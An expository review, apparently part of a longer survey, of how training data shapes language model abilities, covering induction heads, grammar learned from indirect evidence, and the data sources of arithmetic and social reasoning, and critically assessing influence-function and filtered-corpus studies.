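The evidence for similar outcomes also comes from early in training, since the scored periods end within the first 2,000 steps. The heads may be similarly strong by then, but the models could still learn different things later. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form the heads sooner end up with the same abilities as other models. In their experiments, training settings that made the heads form sooner improved the final loss up to a point, then made it worse.

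### The measure of in-context learning

Chen, Luo and Pan found that masking the top samples weakened both the models' induction heads and their in-context learning, and that adding copies of them improved both. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens. Later tokens are easier to predict, so a model that uses its context well should get a negative score. The January 2026 preprint says that a positive score is good, which contradicts the formula. A later version corrects this and plots absolute values, so a higher curve means better in-context learning and the conclusion still holds.

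The score also differs from the one that Olsson and colleagues introduced, which subtracts the loss on the 50th token alone. Suppose a model's loss averages 6.0 over the first 50 tokens, is 4.5 on the 50th and 4.0 on the 500th. The original score is −0.5, and the newer one is −2.0. Most of the newer score comes from the high loss at the start of the text, where the model has almost no context to use. A change in the data that only raised the loss on the first few tokens would therefore look like an improvement in in-context learning on the newer score.

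Even with a better measure, the experiment couldn't show that the heads caused the change, because repetitive text might improve induction heads and, separately, other parts of the network that use context. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such confounders. Disabling a head in a trained model is a more direct test of what it does. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) did this in eight small models and found that disabling the strongest induction head made three of them, including two Pythia models, significantly worse at completing copied text. But disabling the multilayer perceptron in the same layer did about as much damage or more, so induction heads are probably only partly responsible for copying in these models.

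### Copying and learning a task

Few-shot learning often requires more than copying. In the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:", the right answer, "lait", doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt, so an induction head that copies tokens could at best repeat an earlier French word. The looser version of the circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe might help with the format, but the model still has to identify the task and have learned the translation.

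Other attention heads may contribute more to few-shot learning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words and support tasks such as translating a word. The two kinds work independently. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general. Aoyama and colleagues also mention work by Yin and Steinhardt that credits few-shot learning to a different set, function vector heads.

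The sources of token-level copying may therefore not be the sources of few-shot learning. A file full of repeated XML tags, for example, could help a model learn to copy but barely help it learn to recognise a task from examples. The parallel-structures experiment suggests the same, since breaking patterns other than exact repetition did so much damage. Chen, Luo and Pan didn't retrain the larger Olmo models, but the top samples they found for them, such as lists of months with different values, looked more abstract than those for Pythia. This may mean that larger models learn from looser patterns.

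The same method could score training data for concept-level or function vector heads if researchers can define a smooth measure of what those heads do. They would also need to retrain models large enough to learn tasks from examples, and test them both on those tasks and on their loss late in a text. The 14-million-parameter model that gave the clearest results on induction heads is probably too small for most of these tests.

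## Grammar learned without direct examples

Researchers can remove the direct examples of a grammatical construction from a corpus, at least roughly. They write a rule that finds the sentences with the construction, delete them, train a new model on the rest and test whether it has learned the construction anyway. Researchers can't do this for few-shot learning, because nobody can list all the training text that demonstrates it.

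The test uses minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. This pair comes from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of pair:

- A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves.
- A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed herself.

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. The two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words, so neither the topic nor the shared words can explain the model's preference.

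Direct evidence is training text that contains the tested construction, here a reflexive pronoun whose subject includes a relative clause ("that thought about Alice"). Indirect evidence lacks the construction but shares some of its properties. For example, "The actresses healed themselves" has no relative clause, but it shows that "themselves" goes with a plural subject. If models can learn a construction from indirect evidence, searching a corpus for examples of it will miss some of the text they learned it from.

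### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied an odd English construction in which "a" precedes a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. To pass their test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

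Models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70% of the time, and models trained without the 2,448 examples passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. Picking the best of five phrases at random would give 20%, and 47% is well above both figures. Misra and Mahowald also replaced the examples with a made-up word order, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this version scored 37% on the made-up order and about 43% on the real one, which they had never seen. Other English sentences must have helped the models learn the real construction.

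To find out which ones, they removed several kinds of related phrase. Without phrases such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing, the models gave the unseen construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing random text had less effect. Removing the related phrases also had less effect if the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the corpus, so each kind of evidence can partly replace the other. A leave-one-out score for an "a few days" sentence, calculated on the full corpus, would understate how much models can learn from such sentences.

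### Filtered corpora and invented words

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied the same idea to 15 phenomena. For each one, they filtered a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words and trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. Most of the filters had little effect. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this study, gives the average loss of accuracy on the targeted pairs as 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. A few filters had much larger effects. On pairs such as "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear", LSTMs lost 23 points and transformers 8.

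The thesis also covers negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "any" and "ever" that usually need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. LSTMs trained on data without NPIs in one environment, such as after "only", still predicted them there, using what they had learned from other environments.

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) got a mostly negative result in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, repeating each sentence up to 100 times. For example, to test whether a model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself", they inserted the correct sentence itself, a sentence with the same structure but different words ("wug is painting herself"), or a sentence with a different structure ("wug judges her work"). The models learned from the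 test sentences themselves, but for some of the seven grammatical phenomena they learned nothing from sentences that differed only in their words. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

This contradicts the filtering studies less directly than it seems to. Oba and colleagues tested whether a model can work out the gender or number of a new word from at most 100 repetitions of a sentence. In the filtering studies, the models already knew the words well and had thousands of related sentences to learn from. Still, the results from Oba and colleagues suggest that models learn inefficiently from indirect evidence and may need a lot of it.

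### Finding indirect evidence with influence scores

Filtering can show that indirect evidence exists without identifying it, and Misra and Mahowald could only test the kinds of phrase they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to search for this evidence. They took the 15 phenomena and the filters from Patil and colleagues, and an 80% sample of the same Wikipedia text (about 2.44 million sentences). They trained five 67-million-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights.

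Accuracy on minimal pairs has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth substitute. For each pair, let m be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The loss is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The gradient of this loss is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model has no preference and about 0.02 when m is 4. The scores therefore mostly reflect pairs that the model gets wrong or finds difficult. The score for a training sentence is

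r = qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg),

where q is the gradient of the average loss on the pairs, g is the gradient for the sentence and B is the EK-FAC approximation of the inverse Hessian. Dividing by the square root stops sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking. It also means that r no longer estimates how much removing the sentence would change the model.

For each phenomenon and each of the five models, the team removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that the filter had not marked as direct evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights with the same data order and tested it on pairs they had not used for scoring. In control runs, they instead removed either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 that best matched the words in the pairs according to BM25, a standard keyword-search formula.

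Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random sentences in all 75 comparisons. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points across the phenomena, with a median of about 12. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, the team also removed 60,000 randomly chosen direct sentences. The table shows the average accuracy for these five.

| Example pair | All data | Random removed | Keyword matches removed | Direct removed | Indirect removed |
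|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This goose isn't/weren't bothering Edward | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer/suffers | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted/smiled by Tina | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| No man has revealed more than/at least 5 forks | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

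This is strong evidence that the ranking contains causal information. It is much weaker evidence that indirect sentences matter more than direct ones, because the team chose the indirect sentences for their high scores and the direct ones at random. Also, 87% of the direct evidence for the "sketch of lights" pairs stayed in the corpus. Removing the 60,000 most influential direct sentences would have been a fairer comparison.

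### How indirect the evidence is

Direct evidence makes up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the 15 phenomena, and 34% for the other. These shares are low partly because direct evidence is often scarce. Only about 0.01% of the corpus, or roughly 240 sentences, has the construction in the "actresses" pair, so those sentences could fill less than 1% of the list. Direct evidence is far more common among the highest-ranked sentences. For pairs such as "There aren't many/all lights darkening", it makes up 1.2% of the corpus, 15% of the top 60,000 and 90% of the top 100.

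Some of the "indirect" evidence contains the construction itself, because a few of the filters remove a construction only when it includes words from BLiMP's lists. For example, the sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun because "products" isn't on the list. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples got past the filters.

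Other sentences are more clearly indirect evidence. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" scored highly for the "actresses" pairs in all five models. To measure such similarities, the team counted how many of a filter's structural conditions each sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where this count varied, the indirect evidence met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than the random sentences did.

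Related phenomena also shared more evidence than unrelated ones. Two phenomena in the same BLiMP category, such as two types of subject–verb agreement, had an average of 11.7% of their top sentences in common, compared with 5.8% for phenomena in different categories. Two random sets of this size would share about 2.5%, so even unrelated phenomena rely on some of the same text. Grouping the phenomena by overlap recovered three of the five BLiMP categories that contain more than one of the phenomena. When the model was retrained without one phenomenon's evidence, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points on others in its category, but only 0.4 points on the rest.

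The largest losses need a different interpretation. On four phenomena, accuracy fell from above 50% to below it, in one case from 55% to 6%. On a fifth, it fell from 31% to 4%. A model that had merely failed to learn the rule should have no consistent preference, but these models consistently preferred the wrong sentence. The top-ranked sentences push the model towards the right answer on BLiMP's templates, and removing them leaves the sentences that push it towards the wrong one. The held-out pairs use the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, so part of the loss may come from a changed preference for certain phrasings, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The losses also tended to be larger for phenomena that the original models had barely learned.

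### Checking scores against a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues first removed every sentence with a certain property from the training data and retrained, to verify that the original model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores identified those same sentences. They trained their largest models on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, far more than the earlier filtering studies used.

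They compared three ways of scoring. GradSim measures how similar two gradients are and ignores curvature, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC is a simpler version of EK-FAC. For each pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. The numbers below are percentages for the largest models.

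| Example pair | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | GradSim top ten | TrackStar top ten | K-FAC top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few/all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| I'm not playing/I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Which girls ran?/Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37 | 15 | 50 |
| The boy hurt himself/herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

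The scores were worse at finding the sources of facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, a sentence had the relevant property if it mentioned both Paris and France. At most 35% of the top ten sentences had this property for the model above, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 points, so the models had often learned the facts, or learned to guess them, from other text.

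A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "The boy hurt himself". If Dai and colleagues are right about indirect evidence, a good method should give some of these sentences high scores. The selection of pairs also adds noise. For reflexives, only the full model was right on 354 pairs and only the filtered model on 103, so luck probably explains some of the 354.

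The design works only if models learn the property from specific examples, so Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that depend on particular words or rare sentence types. They call this assumption an idealisation. If a model instead learns a property by combining information from many examples, no set of filtered sentences fully isolates it. They conclude that interactions between examples played a considerable role even for the properties they chose, so their results may be too optimistic for abilities like few-shot learning.

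### Why filtering had such different effects

Filtering lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average for Patil and colleagues' transformers, but it lowered accuracy to around or below chance on three of the four phenomena in the table above. This is probably mainly because the filters removed different sentences. For the "actresses" pair, Patil and colleagues removed only reflexives whose subject includes a relative clause, so the model could still learn how "themselves" works from simpler sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the same type of pair but removed every sentence that contained a reflexive pronoun. They filtered NPIs the same way. Their filtered models had to choose between "himself" and "herself" without having been trained on either word, so we would expect accuracy near chance.

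The size of the corpus also matters, because filtering can only weaken an ability that the model would otherwise learn. Dai and colleagues retested the transformers that Patil and colleagues had trained on unfiltered text, and the transformers scored only 53% on the "actresses" pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues' model trained on 130 million tokens scored 60% on the same pairs, and filtering lowered this by less than 3 points. With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered the score by 25 points.

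Like Patil and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues compare the total log-probability of each sentence, which favours shorter sentences. By this measure, filtering lowered accuracy on NPIs from 86% to 54%. When they divided by sentence length, accuracy fell only from 99% to 91%. They argue that this second result is misleading because the grammatical sentence contains an extra word such as "not", so dividing by length favours it even if the model knows nothing about NPIs. Both measures are biased, so the true effect of the filter on NPIs is uncertain. The effect also depends on the test, since the same filter changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on BLiMP's own NPI pairs. In some of those pairs, only the ungrammatical sentence contains an NPI, and a model that has never encountered the word gives that sentence a low probability because the word is unfamiliar.

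Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per condition and gave the full and filtered models their data in different orders. After filtering, accuracy on reflexives was 31% with 1.3 billion tokens and 50% with 5.6 billion, which suggests that the filtered models' preferences were partly arbitrary. The large drops on reflexives and negative polarity items are probably real, but their exact sizes are unreliable.

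These results are compatible because models can often learn a use of a word that is missing from their training data if they can learn from its other uses, but not if all its uses are missing. Whether an ability seems to need direct evidence therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines "direct".

### One sentence out of 60,000

Dai and colleagues' experiment shows that 60,000 sentences matter as a group, but it provides very little evidence about any one of them. Removing the group lowered the score on agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun by 8.6 points more than removing random sentences did, an average of about 0.00014 points per sentence. That difference varied between the five models with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If pairs of models whose training data differs by one sentence vary as much, detecting an effect of 0.00014 points would take about 140 million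 pairs.

The average may not describe any particular sentence either. For the same phenomenon, removing only the top 20,000 sentences reduced performance by 5.4 points, about 63% of the full effect. The higher-ranked sentences therefore seem to matter more on average, but this doesn't show whether their effects are additive. Dai and colleagues also warn that their retraining results don't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

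The structure shared by the top-ranked sentences may explain more than the list of sentences does. A simple control would be to remove 60,000 random sentences that meet as many of the filter's structural conditions as the top-ranked ones do. If accuracy fell as much as it does when the top-ranked sentences are removed, the individual scores would add nothing to a description of the structure.

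## Arithmetic and reasoning: kinds of data rather than documents

When a language model answers a factual question correctly, some document in its training data probably stated the answer. But a model can solve an arithmetic problem without having seen the answer, by applying a procedure it learned from other problems. Researchers have therefore asked whether reasoning abilities come from particular documents or from kinds of data, such as worked solutions and computer code.

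### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and used EK-FAC to estimate each document's influence on a model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple linear equations.

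For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Lower-ranked documents did contain some of the answers to the reasoning questions. A search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in these documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The high-ranking documents often explained a procedure instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

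A document's influence on one reasoning question tended to predict its influence on other questions of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions, and most pairs of different reasoning tasks, showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues report p-values below 0.00000004, but with 5 million documents a correlation of 0.0025 would reach that level, so the p-values don't show that the correlation is strong. The correlation was strongest for slope questions in the larger model. The layout of the solutions seems to have caused some of it, although control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked it.

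Individual documents had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer, and their influence varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents. But a general set can still be small. In the larger model, eight documents accounted for every appearance of a slope procedure in the top 100 for the 20 questions. The top-ranked documents also made up a slightly larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, whereas we would expect a smaller share if reasoning depended on a much broader set.

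The main limitation is that the models might rely on rare documents missing from the sample, in which case every sampled document would seem to have little influence. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the top documents were clearly relevant and a model would hardly need rare text to learn subtraction with small numbers. They also didn't retrain the models without the influential pretraining documents. They tested retraining only with fine-tuning data, where removing high-scoring examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

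### Later tests

Gradients may reflect the form of an answer more than the skill needed to produce it. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON. Across eight models, gradients for different benchmarks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4 after correcting for noise, while gradients for the same benchmark in different types of format had a similarity of about zero.

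This is a serious problem for treating a high gradient score as evidence of a shared skill. It applies less directly to Ruis and colleagues, who scored pretraining documents against complete written solutions and adjusted for curvature. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, many of the answers were a single letter or word, which contains little besides its format.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested more directly whether a model can learn a procedure from a description. They first fine-tuned models on the source code of 100 short Python functions they had invented, along with examples of the functions' inputs and outputs, and then on the source code of 100 others, without examples. The largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, computed the new functions' outputs correctly 37% of the time. Accuracy was very low with either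 stage alone. After the first stage, training on a function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of that function.

So a model can learn a procedure from a description, but only if it also learns from other data how descriptions relate to behaviour. The other data can come later. Cook and colleagues also trained models on all the source code first, and the models learned to run functions they had no examples for only when later training included examples of other functions. An attribution score calculated before that later training would have missed the code's contribution.

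Experiments that change the training data give some further evidence that the kind of data matters. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that first trained on abstract procedural data did better on two commonsense benchmarks. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) grouped influence scores by subject and difficulty. Hard maths problems seemed to help with both maths and code, while easy coding problems helped most with code. When they replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on a maths competition and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a coding test. The competition has 30 problems and the coding test has 400, so the gains are about three and six problems, respectively.

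### Learning two-step arithmetic

The models in these experiments had already trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and code. Lee and colleagues avoided this in *MathaMAGICal* by training models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch. Half of the training data was web text, and the other half came from four families of synthetic arithmetic with equal numbers of tokens:

- Worked examples state a problem in the format of the test and then write out each step, such as 17 × 2 = 34 and 34 + 6 = 40.
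- Primitive facts are unconnected calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418.
- Verbal procedures describe the steps in English, as in "Multiply by 2 to get 34."
- Code traces write the same steps as lines of a program.

The synthetic training data included two-step problems in several orders, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 problems in the missing order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. An audit of the smaller model's web text found no copies of these problems. The larger model solved all 200 a third of the way through its training, while models trained without the arithmetic families solved none.

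Lee and colleagues scored 512-token blocks of text with MAGIC, which carries a derivative backwards through training. In the smaller model, this derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies it by about 10⁵³, which is too large for a standard 32-bit format, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative prevented the overflow, but the clipped scores had an LDS of only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure came from 12 retrainings, so its standard error would be about 0.3 if the scores' predictions were unrelated to the retraining results. The scores may have been useless or modestly informative.

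The scores were much better over short stretches. The table shows which families supplied the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks in four 100-step windows of the larger model's training. The first number in each pair is for the helpful blocks and the second is for the harmful ones. A value of 2 means a family had twice as many blocks in that group as its share of the data would predict.

| Problems solved at start | LDS | Worked examples | Primitive facts | Code traces | Verbal procedures | Web text |
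|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 2.83 / 2.63 | 2.13 / 2.15 | 1.20 / 1.21 | 0.96 / 1.07 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| 17 | 0.86 | 2.64 / 2.43 | 2.14 / 2.16 | 1.39 / 1.41 | 1.21 / 1.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| 89 | 0.99 | 2.10 / 1.92 | 2.40 / 2.48 | 1.51 / 1.48 | 1.15 / 1.16 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| 174 | 0.99 | 1.44 / 1.21 | 1.63 / 1.61 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.83 |

These scores predict changes in loss. In the windows that Lee and colleagues checked, the number of problems solved rose by at most seven, so the scores don't directly explain the later jump in accuracy. Researchers can't simply make the windows longer, because in the smaller model the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400.

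A much simpler method, which compares gradients at one checkpoint, gave a plausible but misleading result. It rated arithmetic as mostly helpful and web text as mostly harmful, as a reader might expect, but its LDS was only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows of the larger model where Lee and colleagues tested it.

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a different batch size, optimiser or smoothing constant, correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. Within a single run, correlations between the rankings for eight test problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.42, although all eight tested the same skill. But mostly the same families dominated the two extremes across these changes and in both model sizes.

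### Why one family can be both most helpful and most harmful

A family with widely spread scores supplies many of the most helpful and most harmful blocks. Suppose two families have normally distributed scores with an average of zero, but the standard deviation is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. About 16% of the first family's blocks score above 2 and another 16% score below −2, compared with about 2.3% at each end for the second family.

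Arithmetic blocks probably have widely spread scores because they change the weights the model uses for arithmetic. Such a change can make a particular test problem easier or harder, depending on the numbers in the block and the model's current errors. Most web text has little effect on those weights.

The average score in each family was close to zero, so adding up the scores would suggest that removing a family makes little difference. To test this, Lee and colleagues went back to the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and continued training on the rest eight times over. They compared removing each arithmetic family with removing blocks at random, using three seeds.

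| Blocks removed | Average problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The four families rank in the same order by how much damage their removal did and by how extreme their scores were. This would happen by chance once in 24 times. But the scores predict the effects of small removals, and removing a whole family for eight passes is a far larger change, so the two rankings could easily have differed.

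The result for worked examples is hard to interpret because they are the only family in the test's format. Without them, the model couldn't solve even the 17 problems it had solved at the start. It may have forgotten how to lay out an answer while still being able to add and multiply. This is plausible because the study's trained models solved up to 99% of problems in some formats but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. If the models trained without worked examples were tested in another format they knew, the results would help show whether they had lost the ability to do arithmetic or only the answer format.

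Removing primitive facts gives better evidence that the content matters, because these facts share neither the test's format nor its chained steps. Without them, the model solved 22 fewer problems (p = 0.015). The effect needs replication, because this was one of five comparisons and the 86-million-parameter model showed a smaller loss that wasn't significant.

Code traces and verbal procedures both write out the same kind of calculation step by step, so each may substitute for the other. Lee and colleagues removed only one family at a time and would have missed such substitution, so the small losses from removing either one don't show that these families are unimportant.

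Data from before a window can matter too. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. The comparison involved only one model of each kind, but the difference is large. Scores from the arithmetic phase did not reflect the earlier code's contribution, and removing the code traces from that phase did no more harm than removing random blocks.

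### Regions of a pretraining corpus

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked in a real corpus for the kinds of training data that support an ability, an approach they call "capability provenance". They scored about 5.7 million documents from the training data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They considered single scores too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents by 24 topics and 24 formats and averaged the scores in each of the 576 combinations. Averaging over 10,000 documents reduces independent errors by a factor of 100, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects a whole category, such as a tendency to favour text in the same format as the test.

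They compared four benchmarks: SocialIQA (everyday social situations), ARC-Challenge (a science exam), and the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU. SocialIQA's profile across the 576 regions correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. SocialIQA drew on question-and-answer forums, customer support and text about literature and social life, while the others drew more on documentation and academic writing.

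One unusual region had a large effect on this result. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that text the classifiers labelled as both literature and customer support scored 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA but below the mean for the other three. With 576 regions, one score of 16 accounts for about 44% of the variance in the profile. If the correlations are linear, leaving this region out would raise all three to roughly 0.35. SocialIQA would still differ from the other three, but by less.

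The scores are also averages per document. The largest region in the corpus has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a region with a modest average could contribute far more in total than one with an extreme average.

The team used machine unlearning, an imperfect substitute for retraining, to test whether the scores reflected the documents' actual effect on the model. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, they compared unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents in each topic with unlearning 1,000 random documents from the same topic. Unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more. The difference was 0.2 points for each half of MMLU and −0.3 for ARC-Challenge, where unlearning random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

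This is reasonable evidence that the scores find relevant groups of documents for SocialIQA. It is weaker evidence for the map of topics, because both sets of documents came from the same topic. A direct test of the map would make the model forget random documents about literature and compare the effect with forgetting random documents from another topic, such as software documentation. The high-scoring documents may also have resembled SocialIQA's questions in format, as worked examples resembled the arithmetic test.

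### Properties that researchers can test

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should identify properties of data that researchers can test elsewhere. They distinguish five questions: which data contributed, what property might explain the contribution, whether that relationship predicts new outcomes, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shape the model's computations. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For instance, removing worked examples clearly changed the test score, but researchers still don't know whether the format or the written steps caused the change.

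The useful property may belong to units smaller than a document, such as tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who tried to make a 160-million-parameter Pythia model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Once the researchers separated these, penalising about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The selected tokens also worked for larger models, but only on the same corpus, so it's unclear whether the property would help clean up a new one.

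Methods that use less compute may find equally useful data. In the pretraining experiments of *DATE-LM* (2025), all the selection methods beat random choice, but a simple filter for educational text was among the best and outperformed a compute-intensive gradient-based method. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) found that gradient-based selection worked well for fine-tuning but took longer than training on all the data. Its faster method, which compares learned representations of the texts, performed about as well. Simple word matching also did well in Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, where many gradient-based methods failed. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) reports promising results for choosing maths problems, but they come from a single run per setting and don't account for the compute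 used for selection.

The amount of compute matters for explaining abilities as well as for choosing data. The social-reasoning study used about 37,000 GPU-hours. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 2,900 GPU-hours, so the compute used in the social-reasoning study would allow roughly a dozen retrainings at that size, each leaving out a different kind of text. These retrainings would measure group effects directly, but only for kinds of text researchers had already thought of. Similarly, the deletion experiment in *MathaMAGICal* would have picked out worked examples and primitive facts without any attribution scores.

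Matlin and colleagues reply that attribution is worth the compute when a broad category contains both helpful and harmful data whose effects cancel out. The arithmetic families appear to be such categories, since they supplied many of the most helpful and most harmful blocks. But nobody has identified a property that distinguishes the helpful worked examples from the harmful ones, and the block rankings changed almost completely from run to run. If researchers found such a property, they could use it to select new examples and check whether models trained with other seeds learned faster. If there is no such property, whether a block helps or harms may depend mostly on the model's state when it trains on that block.

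## Matching text in the corpus and finding causes

Estimating influence takes so much compute that the social-reasoning study scored only a small sample of Olmo 3's training documents. Searching a far larger corpus for the exact words of a model's answer takes a few seconds on ordinary processors. Such a search doesn't show where the model learned its answer, because exact-match tracing gives corroborative attribution, and only contributive attribution is about causes. Some of the documents the search finds have no lasting effect on the model, and it misses some that affect the answer but share few of its words.

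### How to search trillions of tokens

Reading several trillion tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array instead. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, one for each word. In alphabetical order they are:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
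4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Wherever a phrase occurs, a suffix begins with it, and suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in the list. For example, the two suffixes that begin with "the" are in lines 5 and 6. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last lines that begin with it. It finds each one by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain that line, and repeating. With a trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps.

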